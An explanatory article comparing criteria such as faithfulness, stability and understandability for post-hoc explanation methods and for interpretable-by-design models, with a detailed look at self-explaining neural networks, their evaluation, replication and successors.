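# Testing Explanation Methods and Building Interpretable Models: How the Criteria Compare

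## What an explanation of a model is and what it is judged by

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a completed form, into an output, such as a label or a score. Developers fit this function to examples by adjusting its internal numbers, rather than writing it by hand. A neural network has so many of these numbers that no one can follow the whole calculation. An explanation of a model is an account, in terms a person can use, of why the model gave a particular output. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing explanations and criteria for judging them. An audit applies these criteria to the explanations of a finished model without changing the model. A developer can also adopt a criterion as a design goal and build or train a new model to meet it.

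Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. One applicant falls below the passing score, and a separate program lists the factors it identifies as most important: debt relative to income, length of residence, and the age of the applicant's car. One question is whether this list is true of the network, since the score may have depended on something else entirely. Another is whether the bank could have built its network differently, so that a list of this kind would be true.

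Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want explanations of their models, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied this requirement to complex models and warned that explanation software only approximates a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which some models may not allow. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the technical difficulty of checking the approximation remains.

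### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

The bank's list is a post-hoc explanation, which a program computes after training by a method the model was not trained to support. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes post-hoc methods as stand-alone tools for models that are already trained and fixed. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model itself uses to produce its output. If the bank added up points for each answer on the form and refused everyone below a threshold, the points would be a built-in explanation, and the largest deductions would explain a refusal without further software. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Neural networks can have built-in explanations too. In one design Camburu describes, a first module picks a few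 words from a review and a second module predicts the rating from those words alone.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the most forceful case for building explanations into models, at least where decisions are serious. Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, there would be no need for the model. If the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, nobody can tell which applicants those are. Rudin also disputes the usual objection that simple models predict less well, arguing that the difference is often small on tabular data with meaningful features.

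A built-in explanation still needs checking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until someone verifies it, and they cite attention as a case where the claim was called into question. In the text models at issue, attention is a set of weights used to sum the model's internal vectors, one for each word. These weights are part of the model's computation, but Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that an earlier part of the network may already have mixed information between the words, so a high weight at one word's position does not necessarily mean that the word mattered. The same paper says that post-hoc methods dominate in lending and insurance partly because most firms lack the staff to develop a custom interpretable model and buy general-purpose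 models instead.

### Feature attribution

The bank's list is a feature attribution, the most common kind of explanation. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. In Camburu's example, a model rates the sentence "The movie was very good" four stars out of five. An attribution might assign three of the stars to "good" and one to "very".

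Four post-hoc methods come up often. Gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. This measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, and the method treats pixels with large derivatives as important. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

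SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, measures how the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the real input.

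A gradient at a single point can miss a feature that mattered. Suppose savings raise a credit score up to a ceiling. For an applicant well above the ceiling, slightly more or less savings changes nothing, so the derivative is zero and gradient saliency attributes none of the score to savings, even though they raised it. Integrated gradients captures this contribution because it includes gradients from the region where the score was still rising.

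Even careful methods can give different explanations of a model simple enough for anyone to read. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, a lender's score is the smaller of two ratings, income and repayment history, and an applicant has 1 for income and 3 for history. Starting from zero on both, integrated gradients credits the entire score to income, because income is the limiting rating all along the path. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the two ratings can be raised from zero, and it credits each with one half, because whichever is raised second lifts the score from 0 to 1. Both sets of credits add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". So whether a list of credits is true of a model depends partly on what its numbers mean, and a lender who hands over the list should know which method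 produced it.

### The criteria

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. An explanation can reproduce the model's outputs and still be unfaithful, as an example from Rudin shows. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin worked with, both factors correlate with race, so a second model that relied on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Anyone who offered that second model as an explanation would wrongly claim that the original model used race. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simpler than the model probably can't be perfectly faithful. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input, instead of passing or failing a method outright.

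Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The CFPB comment gives the age of an applicant's car as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. Such a reason is faithful but not very plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but not faithful, because a judge who reads a convincing but false account of a risk score may act on it. They conclude that human approval cannot serve as evidence of faithfulness. People who need an explanation do not already know how the model works, so they can only report whether the explanation sounds right.

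Researchers therefore look for ways to test explanations against the model itself. In a removal test, they delete or mask the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) described an early version for images, in which an attribution is good if the classifier's performance falls quickly when the top-ranked pixels are altered first. One weakness is that an image with parts removed may be out-of-distribution, or unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model's response may be arbitrary.

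Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, treat it as a basic requirement, and the intuition is easy to share: two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars should not receive unrelated lists of reasons. (Whether the list survives when the bank retrains its network on the same data is another matter, stability across retrained models.)

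Instability shows that an explanation is unfaithful only if the model handles similar inputs in similar ways, and some models do not. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits first on the second feature of the input. An input with a value of 2.99 for that feature goes down one branch and an input with 3.01 goes down the other, where the tree may use quite different features, so a faithful explanation has to change between the two. On this view, stability is part of understandability, because readers struggle to generalise from erratic behaviour even when the explanation of it is correct.

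Understandability, which some papers call explicitness, is whether the intended reader can grasp and use the explanation. According to the CFPB comment, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can take in hundreds of weights in a linear model, however simple each one is. They add that a machine-learning practitioner may understand a small network of probabilities, while a layperson would want a few weighted features. A faithful explanation is not necessarily understandable. Camburu observes that one could explain any neural network's prediction by writing out the full chain of functions applied to the input, though this complete account would be of no use to anyone.

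### How a criterion becomes a training goal

A developer can constrain a model's structure so that its explanations meet one of these criteria. For example, the points system above can only add up points, so a list of those points is always a true explanation of its score. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one constrained in its form. The constraints range from strict ones, like the points system, to light ones, such as a rule that the score may never fall as income rises. They can also apply to a single layer of a network, as in a concept bottleneck, where the prediction must pass through a layer of named concepts.

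The alternative is to leave the structure alone and change what training rewards. Training searches for the internal numbers that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Ordinarily the loss measures only errors on the task. A regulariser is an extra term that penalises an unwanted property, and the general form is

L = L_task + λ L_criterion

Here L_task measures the prediction errors, L_criterion measures how badly the model does on the chosen criterion, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second relative to the first. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, training gives up more task accuracy for a better score on the criterion if the two conflict. Unlike a structural constraint, which holds for every input, a regulariser penalises poor scores on the criterion only on the training examples, so the developer has to check whether the improvement carries over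 to new ones.

The same formula can sit on either side of the divide between auditing and design. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, measure the fidelity of a local explanation as

F(f, g) = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x

where f is the model, g is a linear explanation of it and x is the input in question. A low value means that the explanation predicts well how the model behaves in the neighbourhood. LIME minimises an error of this kind, together with a penalty on complicated explanations, by adjusting g while f stays fixed. Plumb and colleagues put an approximation of F into the loss as L_criterion. At each training step they fit the best linear g around an example and then adjust f so that the remaining error shrinks. In LIME the number falls because the explanation has moved closer to the model. In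 training it falls because the model has moved closer to something a straight line can describe. Madsen and colleagues decline to call the resulting explanations post-hoc, even when the explanation method is identical to a post-hoc one, because the developer has trained the model to suit it.

An auditor can change only the explanation, while a designer can also change the model until the explanation is true of it. In the decision tree example, an auditor who finds that the explanations jump between 2.99 and 3.01 can only report the jump, since smoothing it over would make them false. A designer can replace the tree with a model that changes gradually, so that similar explanations for the two inputs can both be true. Plumb and colleagues complain that when a post-hoc explanation of an arbitrary model is poor, there is usually no recourse. The auditor can try another method, but the fault may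 lie in the model, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish errors of the model from errors of the attribution method.

The designer is free to change the model, but the resulting explanations then apply to a different model. If the bank retrains its network until the lists of reasons are accurate, future applicants may get true explanations, but an applicant whom the old network scored below the cutoff still does not know why.

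## Self-explaining neural networks: three criteria used as tests and as training goals

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ask that explanations be understandable, faithful and stable. They use these criteria both to test existing explanation methods and to train a new kind of model, the self-explaining neural network (SENN). They report that common post-hoc methods fall short, most visibly on stability. A SENN computes its output by multiplying and adding the numbers in its explanation.

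### From linear regression to a SENN

The starting point is linear regression:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret this model. The inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient θᵢ gives the size and direction of one input's effect, and the model adds the terms without mixing them. They then generalize the model in three steps while trying to keep these advantages.

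Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first let the coefficients depend on the input, so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network computes θ(x). This formula leaves out the offset θ₀, which matters later. A bank could then count debt more heavily against an applicant with a short work history than against one with a long history, and still print a list of points for each of them. Statisticians have studied such varying-coefficient models since 1993, as Zakrisson and Lindholm (2024) recount in *A tree-based varying coefficient model*. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints the model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network, since the network that computes θ(x) can contain any calculation. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) agrees. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want θ(x) to change slowly, so that near any one applicant the model behaves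 like a linear model with fixed coefficients.

Next they replace raw inputs with concepts. A single pixel means little to a person, so a function h(x) turns the image into a short list of numbers, each recording how strongly some feature, such as a diagonal stroke, is present. An expert can supply these features or the network can learn them, and on tabular data h(x) can simply be x. Finally, they allow ways of combining the terms other than plain addition:

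f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

A model of this form counts as self-explaining if it has five properties:

- P1: g is monotone and completely additively separable, so one product cannot alter the effect of another.
- P2: g never falls when one of the products rises (∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0, where zᵢ = θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)).
- P3: θ is locally difference-bounded by h. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood and a number L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x in the neighbourhood.
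- P4: each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- P5: k is small.

The explanation of a prediction is a list of k concept values, each paired with its coefficient. Using addition for g, as in the experiments, satisfies P1 and P2. P4 and P5 depend on the application, and the paper leaves them to the developer, so only P3 has to be enforced through training.

### How each criterion entered the design

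Stability became a term in the loss. If the coefficients were constants, θ would be the derivative of f with respect to the concepts. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the input would then be θᵀJ_h, where J_h is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. The regulariser penalises any departure from this:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

The full training loss is L_y + λL_θ + ξL_h, where L_y is the task loss and ξL_h is a second weighted penalty, for learned concepts.

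When g is a sum, the product rule gives the gradient of f as θᵀJ_h plus the sum of the terms hᵢ∇θᵢ. The regulariser L_θ is the size of that sum, the part of the output's change that comes from changes in the coefficients. This is close to P3 but not equivalent to it. Suppose the lender whose score is the smaller of an income rating and a repayment rating uses coefficients (1, 0) when the income rating is smaller and (0, 1) when the repayment rating is smaller. The regulariser is zero wherever the gradient exists, yet two nearly identical applicants on either side of the dividing line get opposite explanations. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), an early version of the paper by Plumb and colleagues, describes SENN as optimising stability only indirectly. It adds that the regulariser needs a network with this particular structure, so a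 developer cannot apply it to an arbitrary model.

The training loss has no separate term for faithfulness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rely partly on the additive structure, since the products in the explanation are the ones the model adds up, and partly on the same regulariser, which is meant to make the model behave like a linear model near each input as well as have the form of one.

Self-explaining neural networks use a small number of concepts to make their explanations easier to understand. The component h is trained as half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, so that the concepts preserve the information in the input. A sparsity penalty keeps most concepts inactive for any one input. Each concept is presented through its prototypes, the few examples that activate it most strongly, and readers have to decide what these examples have in common.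 The loss does not reward concepts for making sense to people or prevent concept leakage, where a concept carries information that its description leaves out.

The same three criteria also serve as tests. For stability, the authors search the neighbourhood of each input for the worst case of the ratio

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

over inputs x′ near x. For a method that scores raw inputs, its scores take the place of θ, and x takes the place of h(x). With categorical data, where tiny changes are impossible, they compare only real examples that lie close together. For faithfulness they run a removal test one feature at a time and correlate the drops in predicted probability with the relevance scores. In a SENN they remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, which avoids the out-of-distribution images that result from blacking out pixels. Understandability has no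 score, and the paper offers example explanations for inspection.

### One function with several explanations

A small example shows how much these tests can miss. Suppose a SENN works on raw inputs and computes f(x) = x₁x₂, so its output at (2, 3) is 6. The network could use the coefficients (x₂, 0), which are (3, 0) at this point, and so give x₁ all the credit: 3 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 6. It could also use (0, x₁), which gives x₂ all the credit. Both versions compute the same function, so no one could tell them apart from their outputs. Both have all five properties. The coefficients vary smoothly, never by more than the inputs do, and the stability ratio is 1 for both.

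In the version that credits x₁, the second coefficient is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing and x₂ appears irrelevant. But setting the input x₂ to zero changes the output from 6 to 0, because the first coefficient depends on x₂. Zeroing a coefficient therefore tests how the sum is written, whereas changing the input tests what the function depends on.

The regulariser does detect the mismatch. The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), or (3, 2) at this point. Subtracting the coefficients (3, 0) leaves (0, 2), which has size 2.

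| Coefficients | Value at (2, 3) | Credit to x₁ and x₂ | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₂, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 and 0 | 2 |
| (0, x₁) | (0, 2) | 0 and 6 | 3 |
| (x₂/2, x₁/2) | (1.5, 1) | 3 and 3 | about 1.8 |
| (x₂, x₁) with offset −x₁x₂ | (3, 2) | 6 and 6, with an offset of −6 | 0 |

The regulariser also penalises the even split in the third row, which both the Shapley value and integrated gradients would give with a baseline of zero. A low penalty means that the coefficients correctly reflect how the output responds to small changes, not that they divide the output fairly among the inputs.

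Only the last row has a penalty of zero, and it needs an offset that varies with the input. Without the offset, the coefficients (3, 2) would produce 12 instead of 6, and the smallest possible penalty at this point would be about 1.66. More generally, with raw inputs and no offset, the penalty can be zero everywhere only if doubling all the inputs doubles the output, but doubling them quadruples x₁x₂. A large λ therefore not only selects the best explanation of a given function but also pushes training towards a different function.

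Zakrisson and Lindholm point out that this ambiguity is general. Any term βⱼ(x)xⱼ can be rewritten as a term in another feature xₖ by including the ratio xⱼ/xₖ in the coefficient of xₖ. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find the intended coefficients when they may depend on every input. In practice, they saw little harm from this. They fitted their own version, which uses decision trees instead of a neural network, to simulated data with eight features, and it recovered the coefficient functions they had chosen with reasonable accuracy. The main error was that a feature with no true effect received some weight because it was correlated with a feature that had one.

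Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, got worse results with a later design in which a neural network also produces the coefficients of a linear formula. They trained a mesomorphic network on noisy data from 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. At one test point, the true local effects were 0.667 and 0.905, but the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009. Its predictions were still close to the best possible, with a mean squared error of 0.0115 against a noise floor of 0.01. The offset had absorbed nearly everything, so the explanation would lead a reader to conclude that neither input mattered. Two design differences probably explain the contrast with Zakrisson and Lindholm's results. Zakrisson and Lindholm hold the offset constant, so the coefficients have to capture the structure, whereas the mesomorphic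 network's offset is free. The mesomorphic network also has a penalty on large coefficients, which favors concentrating the prediction in few terms.

### Accuracy and stability results

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's SENN reached 99.11% accuracy without the regulariser and 98.7% at λ = 1, the strongest setting they tried. On COMPAS, which pairs defendants' records with risk scores from a proprietary algorithm, it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 78.56%, which they consider on par for a model of its size.

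The MNIST figures suggest that the regulariser reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on an easy dataset. The COMPAS comparison shows that a SENN can beat a plain linear model, but not how much accuracy its structure loses relative to an unconstrained neural network. In the published reviews of *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), NIPS reviewers asked for harder datasets and fuller accuracy figures.

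Raising λ made the coefficients more stable on COMPAS and on a breast-cancer dataset. High values reduced accuracy, but the regulariser often improved it, which somewhat surprised the authors. They also compared the explanations for two people in the COMPAS data whose records differed only in whether they were African American. The two explanations were more consistent with the regulariser.

SENN had much lower stability ratios than LIME, SHAP and the other post-hoc methods on every dataset compared. In one example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's conference poster, adding a little random noise to an image of a 7 left the predicted probability almost unchanged. The ratio was 6.23 for LIME and 0.01 for SENN. Five other post-hoc methods ranged from 0.91 for integrated gradients to 1.66 for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn.

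The evidence for understandability consists of examples. In one, a concept whose prototypes are mostly diagonal strokes, common in 7s, counts strongly towards the prediction. In another, the network mistakes a deer for a ship, and its explanation suggests that a blue background caused the error. Such an explanation would be useful to a developer, but the paper does not test whether people other than the authors read the concepts the same way.

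### Was the comparison fair?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could differentiate through a SENN, so they used gradients to search for the nearby input that changed its explanation most. They could not do this for the post-hoc methods, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones, with a limit of 200 queries for most methods and 40 for LIME. Their companion audit of post-hoc methods also limited SHAP to 40. A weaker search tends to miss the worst cases, which makes a method look more stable than it is. The difference therefore favoured the post-hoc methods, and a better search would probably have widened the gap between them and SENN.

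Other differences also favoured SENN. LIME and SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, and the authors allowed 100 samples per explanation. Two runs on the same input can therefore disagree, and dividing that disagreement by a very small distance between inputs gives a very large ratio. Some of LIME's apparent instability may be sampling noise that a larger sample would reduce. Perturbation methods are also not unstable in principle. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a stability bound for a continuous variant of LIME, although the bound loosens as the model's gradients get steeper.

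The ratios are also based on different quantities. On images, the SENN explanation is a short list of coefficients on concepts, while the other methods score pixels or patches. Multiplying every score in an explanation by ten would raise its ratio tenfold without changing its meaning. The companion audit says that no value of the ratio is ideal in itself and uses it only to compare methods, which is hard when their scores are on different scales. The gap between 6.23 and 0.01 is unlikely to be wholly an artefact, but it does not mean that SENN is 600 times more stable.

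The comparison is weaker still for faithfulness. If removing a feature means zeroing its coefficient, the drop in a SENN's class score is exactly θᵢhᵢ. The test then correlates θᵢ with a product that contains θᵢ, so a high correlation is nearly guaranteed when the concept values are positive and similar in size. LIME and SHAP have no such advantage, because an auditor has to alter the input to test them. The poster's formula removes the input xᵢ, not its coefficient, but it is unclear which operation produced the published results on tabular data. If the authors altered the inputs for every method, the comparison is fair on this point. If they zeroed coefficients for SENN, it would have passed even with the misleading explanation of x₁x₂ above.

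### Criticism, replication and successors

One of the NIPS reviewers rated the paper below the acceptance threshold. The reviewer wrote that computing θ(x) with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability", and accepted that the stability condition helps, but only in a very small region around each input, whereas people usually want to know how one case compares with the rest of the data. The reviewer seems right about what the explanation leaves out. A bank using a SENN could tell an applicant how many points she lost because of her debt, but not why her debt counted for twice as much as her neighbour's, since that answer lies inside the network that computes θ.

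Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts, the other half of a SENN's explanation. P3 constrains the coefficients but doesn't limit how fast the concepts change. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts using the original SENN code, then searched for small alterations to an image of a 9 that would make its concept values resemble those of a 2 while the network still classified it as a 9. They succeeded, and the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, the concept values of an altered image were typically closer to those of an image of some other digit than an ordinary image's are to those of its nearest match of the same digit.

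The stability ratio cannot reveal this failure because the change in concepts is in the denominator, so the ratio falls as the concepts change more in response to a tiny alteration. Zheng and colleagues also tested a network that classifies images by their distance from learned prototypes. Because its coefficients are constant, its ratio is zero, the best possible value, at every input. After their attack, the explanation for an image of a 2 showed a prototype of a 0 as the closest match, although the network still classified the image as a 2.

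Four graduate students, including Hussain and Hoenes, rebuilt SENN from the paper's description after finding what appeared to be a major bug in the public code. Their paper, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, confirmed the high accuracy, and their code page of the same name lists 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. But as they strengthened the regulariser, accuracy fell considerably more than the original paper reported, and they struggled to find explanations that made sense. They blame the way SENN learns and displays concepts. A sparsity penalty limits how many concepts are active but does not stop them from overlapping, so one concept might respond to both the thickness and the roundness of a digit. Showing the examples that activate a concept most is also an arbitrary choice, and showing those that activate it least could suggest another meaning. A different autoencoder, designed to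 separate such factors, made the concepts easier to read, but they still overlapped. Hussain and colleagues caution that their failure does not invalidate the original results. It does suggest that the published examples were better than typical ones.

The paper also corrects the common assumption that a positive coefficient θᵢ means a concept supports the prediction. The concept's value hᵢ may be negative, so readers need the product θᵢhᵢ. The stability ratio, however, measures only the stability of θ.

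Researchers still use the original design. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the three-part loss for a program that learns by trial and error to allocate network capacity. Others have changed the parts that drew criticism. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the explanations by reducing each link between a feature and a class to positive, negative or neutral, and by using about five features per class.

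Several designs from 2026 address the ambiguity in the coefficients. Hammer and colleagues say that a gradient penalty like SENN's is ideal in theory. In practice, however, gradients of deep networks can reflect very local noise, and training on them requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. They instead use a fidelity penalty like that of Plumb and colleagues, and treat the network's own coefficients as the local linear explanation. In the experiment above, this brought the coefficients to 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true effects, with almost no change in prediction error.

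The improvement does not extend to every measure of faithfulness. On simulated data with abrupt steps, Hammer and colleagues measured the error in predicting the model's response to small changes, which closely resembles the training penalty. They report an error of 0.13 with the penalty, 3.95 without it, and 3.20 for LIME. On a different faithfulness measure for the same data, where higher is better, their model scored 0.72 and SHAP scored 0.86.

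*LiD-GLM* (2026) addresses the same problem in a model that adds a flexible part to a linear one, where the flexible part can absorb or cancel the linear effects. After training, the method finds the component of the flexible part that a linear function could express and moves it back into the linear coefficients.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, replace the network that outputs coefficients with an explicit fitting procedure. A large pretrained model finds the training examples most similar to the case being predicted. The system then fits a linear correction to those examples, adds it to a linear rule shared by the whole dataset, and uses the combined rule to predict. Its accuracy across 386 evaluations was 1.1 percentage points below that of the pretrained model alone. The features' contributions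 and a baseline add up exactly to each class score, and anyone can rerun the fit. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not show how the features influenced the choice of similar examples or the resulting coefficients.

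## Which criteria the two approaches share and which belong to one alone

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used faithfulness, stability and understandability both as tests and as training goals, but researchers have proposed many other criteria. Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, according to *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), which summarises a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl where he spoke. Many of these are the same property under different names. Of the rest, some apply only to methods that explain a finished model, and others only to models that are yet to be built.

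### Lists written for audits

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) give the broadest list in *Unifying VXAI*, a literature review. They collected 362 publications that introduced automatic scores for explanations, merged the scores into 41 groups, and sorted the groups under seven criteria. They call faithfulness "fidelity" and stability "continuity". They use parsimony (brevity) and plausibility as stand-ins for understandability, which they think only studies with people can establish. Consistency means that a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Coverage means that it gives some explanation for every input, and efficiency combines computing time with the range of models the method can handle.

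Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly, but only two measure consistency and one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues also put fidelity first, because an explanation that doesn't have to be true could be anything. They warn against relying on any single criterion. A method that named the same concept for every input would be perfectly stable, consistent and brief, but almost certainly wrong about the model.

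The older Co-12 list, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, has twelve properties in three groups. Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity (whether the explanation is specific to the prediction) and covariate complexity (how complicated its features are). Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation, while context, coherence and controllability concern its user. Dembinsky and colleagues left out composition, confidence, context and controllability, mostly because no automatic score captures them. A bank that used only their list could check whether its refusal letters are short and accurate, but not whether the reasons matter to applicants.

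The Dagstuhl participants put more weight on criteria that involve people. They distinguish perceived understanding, which users report, from actual understanding, which a researcher tests. For auditing, they recommend actual understanding, fidelity, stability, coverage and the auditor's own reported trust in the system. Trust is an odd criterion here, since an auditor who reads accurate explanations of a bad model ought to trust it less. By "auditing" they mean judging a whole system for qualities such as fairness, which is a broader task than testing explanations, and they acknowledge that explanations are not enough for all of it. For example, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

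### Lists written for design

Rudin's requirement is the least formal. She says developers should constrain a model's form so that people in its field can understand it, and that the right constraint varies by field.

*The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) lists five needs for applications in which people act directly on predictions. An explanation should arrive within seconds, reflect the model's actual decision process or at least come with a level of confidence, suggest something the user can do, make sense to people outside computer science, and not differ drastically between similar cases. The journal version, *Viewpoint* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2025), lists the same five. Swamy and colleagues argue for building new models, but the needs they list are requirements for explanations, and they use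 them to judge post-hoc methods as well as their own designs.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a person who understands a model can predict its outputs. Nobody could check this directly for every input, since even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. So the model should first compress its input into a few variables that keep everything relevant to the output. With eight yes-or-no variables, only 256 cases remain. Each variable must also match what the user means by its name, so that a variable called "red" is active for the things the user calls red.

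Finally, the model must combine the variables in a way that this user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is likely when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot reproduce this pattern, but a researcher who can also reason with a sum that bends at some point can, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

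Barbiero and colleagues treat several older criteria as consequences of these conditions. Sparsity and completeness follow from the compression, and faithfulness follows from the shared meanings. None of the conditions requires stability. Barbiero and colleagues reject post-hoc feature attribution altogether, because it scores the original inputs and does not guarantee that a small sufficient set of variables exists. Their rejection depends on the aim of predicting every output, which is a much larger task than a bank has when it owes one applicant four accurate reasons.

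*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also objects that the conditions do not specify how violating one of them leads to a concrete failure in an existing method. It adds that researchers who look only for structure that people can read may overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns similar conditions into constraints that can each serve as a metric or as a building block. One constraint concerns the meaning of concepts. For example, if a person sees a change to an image as enlarging an apple, the model's score for "size" must rise. An auditor could count how often a finished model breaks this rule, while a designer could penalise violations during training or choose a structure that prevents them.

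### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | In an audit | In design | Can one hold without the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation matches what the finished model does | The model's structure or training makes its explanations true | Yes. A post-hoc method can be right about a model nobody designed for it, and a built-in explanation can mislead, as SENN's coefficients for x₁x₂ do |
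| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | The model itself handles similar inputs in similar ways | Yes. Random sampling can make the explanations of a smooth model erratic, and a method can give smooth but false explanations of an abrupt one |
| Understandability | The intended reader can grasp and use the explanation | The model combines a few meaningful variables in a way the reader can follow | Yes. A readable summary can describe an unreadable model, and a small model can use variables its reader has never heard of |
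| Works on any model | The method needs little or no access to the model's internals | Not a goal, since the explanation belongs to one model | Yes. Most built-in explanations give it up |
| Sensitivity to the model's weights | Scrambling the weights changes the explanation | Automatic if the weights are the explanation | Yes. A post-hoc method can pass this test and still be unfaithful |
| Cost per explanation | Computing time for each case | Close to zero, because the explanation comes with the prediction | Yes. Some post-hoc methods are also fast |
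| Cost in accuracy | None, since the model stays as it was | Accuracy lost relative to the best unconstrained model | Yes. An audit is free in this sense even where a redesign would be expensive |
| Coverage | The method returns an explanation for every input | The explained variables account for the whole prediction | Yes. A method can explain every case and leave most of each prediction out |
| Explained variables are the ones the model computes with | The auditor has to show that the model uses them | The prediction passes through them | Yes. An ordinary network may happen to use a variable the auditor names |

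For a post-hoc method, faithfulness measures the gap between the explanation and the model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a fully readable model has no such gap, and they would score it on ordinary predictive performance instead. This works for a points system but not for a model that is only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues describe models that answer questions by chaining small networks with names such as "filter" and "find the largest number". Anyone can read the chain, but little guarantees that the network called "filter" actually filters. An auditor would have to test such a model's explanations much as if they were post-hoc.

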